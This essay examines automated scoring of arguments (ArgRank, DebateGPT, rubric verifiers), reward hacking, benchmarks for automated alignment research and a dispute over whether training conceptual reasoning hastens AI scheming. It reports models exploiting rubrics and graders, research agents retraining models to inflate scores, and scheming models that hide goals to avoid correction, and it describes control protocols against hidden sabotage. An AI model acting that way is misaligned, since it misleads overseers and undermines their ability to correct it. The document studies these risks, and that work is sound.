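Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, score a debate from the relations between its statements, with no questioner and no judge of the whole. Their algorithm, ArgRank, is based on PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them. It works as follows:

1. Each statement in the debate becomes a point in a graph, with a link to every other statement.
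2. A small language model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another, gives each link a weight. A weight near 0 means contradiction, 0.5 is neutral, and a weight near 1 means support.
3. All statements start with equal authority. They repeatedly pass it along their links, with more going along heavier links, until the ratings settle.
4. The program averages the ratings of each party's statements and scales the results so that they sum to 1.

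Suppose a two-boxer says "The contents are already fixed" and "Nothing the player does can change what is in the boxes", which is nearly the same point. A one-boxer says "One-boxers end up rich" and "The choice is evidence of what the predictor did". Suppose also that the link between the two-boxer's statements has a supporting weight of 0.9, the link between the one-boxer's statements has a neutral weight of 0.5, and every link between the two sides has a weight of 0.2.

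Each two-boxing statement then sends its own side 69% (0.9 ÷ 1.3) of the authority it passes on, while each one-boxing statement sends only 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). With PageRank's usual setting, which shares out 15% of the authority equally in each round, the two-boxer wins by 0.57 to 0.43. The debater who repeated a point has beaten the one who made two different points, much as a paraphrase changed an ArgLLM's verdict.

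Standard PageRank also handles attacks badly because it uses only the relative weights of the links leaving a statement. A statement that contradicts all the others equally therefore has the same effect as one that supports them all equally.

Bricman and colleagues tested the program's parts as well as the whole. One test used valid arguments such as "If the dog detects an intruder, it barks. It doesn't bark. So it doesn't detect an intruder", along with similar fallacies. The smallest model for weighting links rated a randomly chosen valid argument above a randomly chosen fallacy about 70% of the time, and the largest about 48%, no better than guessing. When the researchers rearranged the sentences so that some valid arguments became implausible, as with a dog that barks only when there is no intruder, models of every size scored at about chance. Their earlier ratings had apparently depended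 on whether the sentences made sense together rather than on whether the logic was valid.

To test the whole program, the researchers used ChatGPT to help write 35 debates between two parties, and three team members voted on who had won each one. ArgRank agreed with the majority in 19 debates (54%), and a method based on ASPIC+ agreed in 28 (80%). But to use the ASPIC+ method, someone had to translate each debate into formal arguments by hand and decide which premises should outrank which, so its verdicts relied on a good deal of human judgement.

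ArgRank also provided the reward for training a language model called DebateGPT. The model wrote all sides of a debate, ArgRank scored the parties, and training made the statements of high-scoring parties more likely. The updated model then wrote new debates, and the process repeated. Some debates included facts that belonged to no party, to keep the arguments connected to the real world. In some, a party's reward also rose or fell when another party did well. A simple filter gave badly formed text a reward of 0.

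The trained model beat its starting version in 59% of 64 debates. That is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good debaters would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. Wins were apparently determined by ArgRank score, so even a larger margin would have shown mainly that the model had learned to raise that score. Larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, tended to beat smaller ones, which is some evidence that the score measures more than noise, though the larger versions may simply have been more fluent or better at staying on topic. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

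### How training weakens a score

Suppose a judge gives one point for every argument it accepts, and accepts 90% of good arguments and 30% of weak ones. If models usually write about three arguments, the score is informative, because models that write better arguments score higher. But a model trained on this score can also raise it by writing more arguments. Going from three good arguments to six adds 2.7 points on average, while adding ten weak ones adds 3. Weak arguments are much easier to write, so training will probably favour them. The judge will then wrongly accept more arguments, even though its error rates haven't changed, because the answers contain far more weak ones.

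Researchers have measured this effect with reward models, which predict human preferences. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that raising the score from such a model past a certain point lowered quality, as measured by a better reward model.

Being vague can also raise a debater's score. If the one-boxer in the ArgRank example made both statements so vague that they neither supported nor contradicted anything, all their links would have a weight of 0.5, and the one-boxer's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.45. A human judge might notice the vagueness, but the program cannot penalise it.

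Scoring a model directly on its commitments gives it an incentive to make none, because a model with no commitments can't contradict itself. In the six-move exchange, the model could have avoided contradiction by replying at the start that the answer depends on one's decision theory. Penalizing retractions more heavily strengthens this incentive, because it makes every claim riskier.

Henselmans and colleagues used their score, which penalises hedging, only for evaluation. A model trained to raise it could learn the opposite strategy, dropping its qualifications and refusing to concede even when the objection is good. A model could also combine both strategies, by being vague about the disputed point and firm about everything else.

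### Rewards from a model critic

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on its own judgements of argument quality, and their experiment shows how a preference for firmness can develop. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style they measured. The share of indirect answers to everyday advice questions fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The model also accepted users' framing more readily. The researchers suggest that this is because a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premises available, which are the ones in the question.

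The researchers had expected the judge to prefer long answers, so they subtracted a penalty for length. The average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The penalty compared each answer only with the seven others written for the same prompt, so it had no effect on growth that all eight shared. A penalty for shallow or repetitive arguments would be harder to get right, because those flaws are harder to measure than length.

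Training also made the judge less useful. Its agreement with people held steady on the pairs of arguments it could decide, but the share it couldn't decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A developer who looked only at agreement on decided pairs would have missed this.

Prompting alone achieved most of the gain in decisiveness. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the original model changed its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the trained model. It also sided with both narrators of a dispute less often. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, far more often than the trained model.

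### Rewards from written rubrics

A written rubric might be harder to exploit than a general impression of quality. The rubric for each question lists weighted criteria, and a model called the verifier checks which ones the answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

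Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with such rewards. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results. At each stage of training, the researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

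| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, followed by a decline | 0.316, at the end of training |
| Change in overall quality, medicine (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
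| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Training produced real gains, especially with the strong verifier, whose model was still improving on HealthBench when training stopped. With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The verifiers typically erred by accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The mix of errors was similar for both verifiers, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

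The last two rows of the table come from judges who compared the trained and original models without seeing the rubric. Quality fell even with the strong verifier. In the medical run, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

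Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are partly to blame. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as an error. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly. This is only a correlation, but it fits what the rubrics rewarded.

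A rubric for philosophical arguments would probably have the same weakness. It could give an essay on Newcomb's problem credit for mentioning that the boxes' contents are fixed, responding to the fact that one-boxers end up richer, and considering that the player might be a simulation. A model could meet all three criteria in three shallow sentences. The rubric would also need to penalise bad reasoning, so a verifier would have to be able to recognise it.

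Several groups are trying to reduce or detect this kind of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same one twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can see when a model begins to exploit each one (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

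Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, while the reward kept rising. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

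To find that out, the researchers needed judges they trusted more than the reward. Their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. No one has shown that models agree this well with experts when judging arguments about Newcomb's problem, and three frontier models could easily favor the same confident style. Developers who trained on an argument score would therefore need experts who can't see the score to rate new arguments at several stages of training.

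## Judging alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers can measure some of it, for example by counting how often a model lies on a fixed set of prompts before and after training it with a new method. Other parts rest on argument. Nobody can yet test whether a system far more capable than today's would deceive its developers, so a plan to prevent this has to rely on forecasts and the reasons for believing them.

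The difference between research that a benchmark can score and research that produces an argument matters more as AI companies give alignment research to AI systems. With a benchmark, an AI system can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that score well. Someone has to judge an argument, and the judge may increasingly be another model.

### Failures that a benchmark can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its score, then tried again.

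Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (result after training − result before) ÷ (1 − result before)

If a model was honest on 60% of prompts before training and 80% afterwards, it achieved 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method with shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 0.53. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

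For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

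The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent had trained the same model again to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was the method that Chen and colleagues reported for any failure.

A less visible problem is that the winning methods probably made models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points on instruction-following. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to have lowered all ten scores.

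In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model.

Even in this measurable case, part of the conclusion depends on argument. The benchmarks and audits are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers can also build benchmarks only for failures that someone has thought of.

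### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can decide, as experienced researchers do, which experiments are worth running. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have motivated 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also recorded how confident they were.

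The researchers agreed surprisingly little. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the preferences of the two people in the other discussion pair. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
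| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

So overall, discussion didn't increase agreement with outsiders. It seems to have helped only when the researchers ended up confident, and that result is based on just 65 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. On the 50 pairs where a researcher from outside the discussion had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

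The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others ranged down to about 41%.

### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5 scored at the top of this range, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do as well is about even. The pairs also overlap, because they contain only 50 different proposals and some appear in ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of those could lose 11 percentage points.

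Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's results weren't just luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. It also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

That last figure implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, the pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This is well below chance, and Baig and colleagues found a likely reason. They had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A score below chance can therefore come from a consistent preference for something experts don't value. With only 18 pairs, this score could also be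 bad luck.

TASTE can't reliably rank the models because its margin of error is 10 points, and reducing that to 3 would take more than a thousand pairs. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 60% and 77%, but the researchers who scored 77% had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the models had not. A researcher working alone might well score lower.

The models weren't close to reliable on this task, even though an expert saw a clear difference in each pair. A developer shouldn't let any of these models choose research projects unsupervised.

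### Ground truth or taste?

Each label in TASTE records what one confident researcher preferred. No one ran the proposed projects to find out whether that researcher was right. Baig and colleagues say that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify.

In the recorded discussions, 37% of disagreements came from problems that more care or information could fix. One researcher had misread the proposal (17%), one didn't know about earlier work (9%), both found the text confusing (6%), or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question (5%).

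Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. It may take years to find out whether these expectations are right. In 21%, the researchers differed on how important, practical or original a project was, or on how much each of these should count. The word "taste" fits this group best. The remaining 19% had other causes.

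Each label therefore combines a reading of the text, a forecast and a preference. Such labels are reasonable for catching bad judgement but risky to train on. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained on many such labels could get good at predicting ten people's choices without getting better at choosing research.

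Other projects have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used how quickly a paper gathers citations as its standard. Models were bad at predicting this, but Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure. A flawed paper on a fashionable subject can gather them quickly.

Experimental results are a better standard where they exist. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less computation, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

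A current model can beat experts at designing experiments when the designs are judged by their results. This doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, and TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether the model would have chosen one worth solving.

### A safety proposal as an argument graph

An argument graph can separate the parts of a judgement about alignment research. One proposal in TASTE is about AI control, which uses safeguards, such as a second model that looks for sabotage, to keep a model's work safe even if the model is trying to cause harm. People or models test these safeguards by playing the attacker. They usually know the safeguards' rules, but a model working inside the safeguards would also notice clues such as delayed responses. The proposal is to measure whether such clues make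 attacks more successful, using a task where the attacker tries to hide a security flaw in a program.

A reviewer might write down six arguments:

- *p*: Run the study, because it will show which clues developers should hide.
- *q*: The clues probably make little difference, so the study would find nothing useful.
- *r*: Finding no difference would be useful, because developers could then stop worrying about the clues.
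- *s*: Results from current models won't apply to more capable ones, which are the main concern.
- *t*: The clues that help attackers most today will also be the ones that matter later.
- *u*: More capable models will mainly exploit clues that current models can't use.

Arguments *q* and *s* attack *p*. Argument *r* attacks *q*, and *t* attacks *s*. Arguments *t* and *u* contain incompatible predictions, so they attack each other.

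Nothing attacks *r*, so the program accepts it and rejects *q*. The other four arguments are undecided, and the grounded extension is {*r*}. The two preferred extensions are {*p*, *r*, *t*}, in which the clues carry over to later models and the study is worth running, and {*r*, *s*, *u*}, in which the clues don't carry over and the case for the study fails.

If the reviewer drew the graph correctly, the likelihood of finding no difference is no longer a reason against the study, and anyone who supports the study has to answer *s*, because {*p*, *r*} alone isn't admissible. Two reviewers who disagree can stop discussing *q* and concentrate on whether *t* or *u* is right.

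Running the study once would cover only current models, so it wouldn't show whether the most useful clues change as models become more capable. Repeating it on several generations of models would provide some evidence, but how far to extend the pattern to much more capable models would still be a matter of judgement.

The reasons for disagreement in TASTE appear in different places in this graph. A reviewer who misreads the proposal has the wrong version of *p*. A reviewer who knows that another team has already published the experiment can add an unanswered attack on *p*, and the program then rejects *p* under all four standard semantics. Different expectations about facts appear as the conflict between *t* and *u*.

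But disagreements about importance don't appear in the graph. TASTE asks which of two proposals is better, and both might be worth running. If *p* and the argument for a rival study were both in the grounded extension, the graph would give no reason to prefer either. Reviewers would still have to decide how much each result would matter and whether it would justify the time and money.

### Persuasive work that passes review

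If this kind of research is automated, models may produce work that looks convincing but isn't very good. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgement is flawed and people miss the errors.

Developers can often test within days whether an idea makes a model more capable, but a mistake in an argument about the safety of future systems might not show up until those systems exist. Developers would then filter out poor ideas about capabilities much more reliably than poor ideas about safety, even if the same model wrote both. A company could adopt a safety plan because nobody had found the flaw in it.

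TASTE suggests that an ordinary review would miss a lot. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and about four more to discuss it, and misreading was a common reason for disagreement. Automated research would also produce more work to review. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study wrote a short paper for each method because there were far too many methods for people to check by rerunning them.

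Using models as reviewers could make the problem worse if the models that write research learn what gets a good review. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, and as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but that combination would be worrying in a model that writes alignment research for AI reviewers.

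A laboratory could measure part of this risk by planting flaws in sound proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch. But somebody has already thought of the planted flaws, so a good result would be weaker evidence that reviewers catch unfamiliar mistakes. Debate might also bring out flaws that a hurried reader would miss.

### Should developers improve conceptual reasoning on purpose?

If weak judgement lets bad safety research through, an obvious response is to train models to judge arguments better. The main reason to do so, given by Cooper and colleagues, is that once AI systems match human experts at work that reduces AI risk, they may produce far more of it than people do. Much then depends on whether they reach that level before they gain dangerous abilities. Selectively improving the reasoning this work needs, including reasoning about how to govern AI and how to prevent catastrophic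 failures of cooperation, could change which comes first.

Ordinary training may not do this soon enough, because it depends on plentiful feedback. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check. The contrast between TASTE and TasteVal fits this pattern.

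williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that this would be a mistake. In this view, the AI systems that people worry about are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that they don't quite want what their developers intended. What mostly keeps them from scheming, or secretly working towards their own goals while appearing cooperative, is the very weakness that this training would remove.

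This is plausible because scheming takes a lot of conceptual reasoning. A model would have to turn a jumble of tendencies into goals that it pursues across different situations. It would have to recognise that its developers might change those goals, and conclude that behaving well for now is the best way to prevent that. It might also need to predict what copies of itself will do when it can't communicate with them. DTBench, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, includes questions about such situations.

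williawa also regards this weakness as almost independent of a model's overall ability. If so, developers could get a lot of useful work from models that are strong in other ways but poor at philosophy. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study seem to be an example, since they improved ten kinds of behaviour without having to settle any deep question about alignment. Making models better at conceptual reasoning could bring scheming forward and shorten the period in which such work is possible.

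According to williawa, the essay arguing for the training acknowledges this objection and calls the effect on scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". But it predicts that better conceptual reasoning will speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming.

They could add that weak reasoning is a poor long-term safeguard. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are already rising steadily, so the weakness may disappear, and it would be better for models to help find a lasting solution before then. A model that reasons poorly might also accept a bad argument for doing something harmful. And narrow work on known failures won't be enough if the most serious failures are ones nobody has a benchmark for.

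An opponent can reply that a temporary safeguard is still worth keeping. If models would learn to reason this way in two years without special training, teaching them to do it in one would halve the time available for safer kinds of work. The rising scores also weaken the claim that ordinary training neglects the skill, although progress could still be too slow for safety research.

A possible compromise is to train a separate judge, such as LMCA's fine-tuned version of Qwen, which only rates critiques. It can't act by itself, so improving its judgement presumably adds less risk than improving a powerful agent that can write code and run experiments. But a small judge may fail on difficult arguments about future systems, and an agent with access to its ratings could learn from them.

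The two sides mainly disagree about how much this training would help safety research compared with how much it would help scheming. Researchers could study this by training one of two copies of a model to judge arguments, then comparing the copies on TASTE and on audits for deception. More deception in the trained copy would support williawa's view. Finding no increase would be harder to interpret, because a model that had become better at scheming might also have become better at hiding it from the audit.
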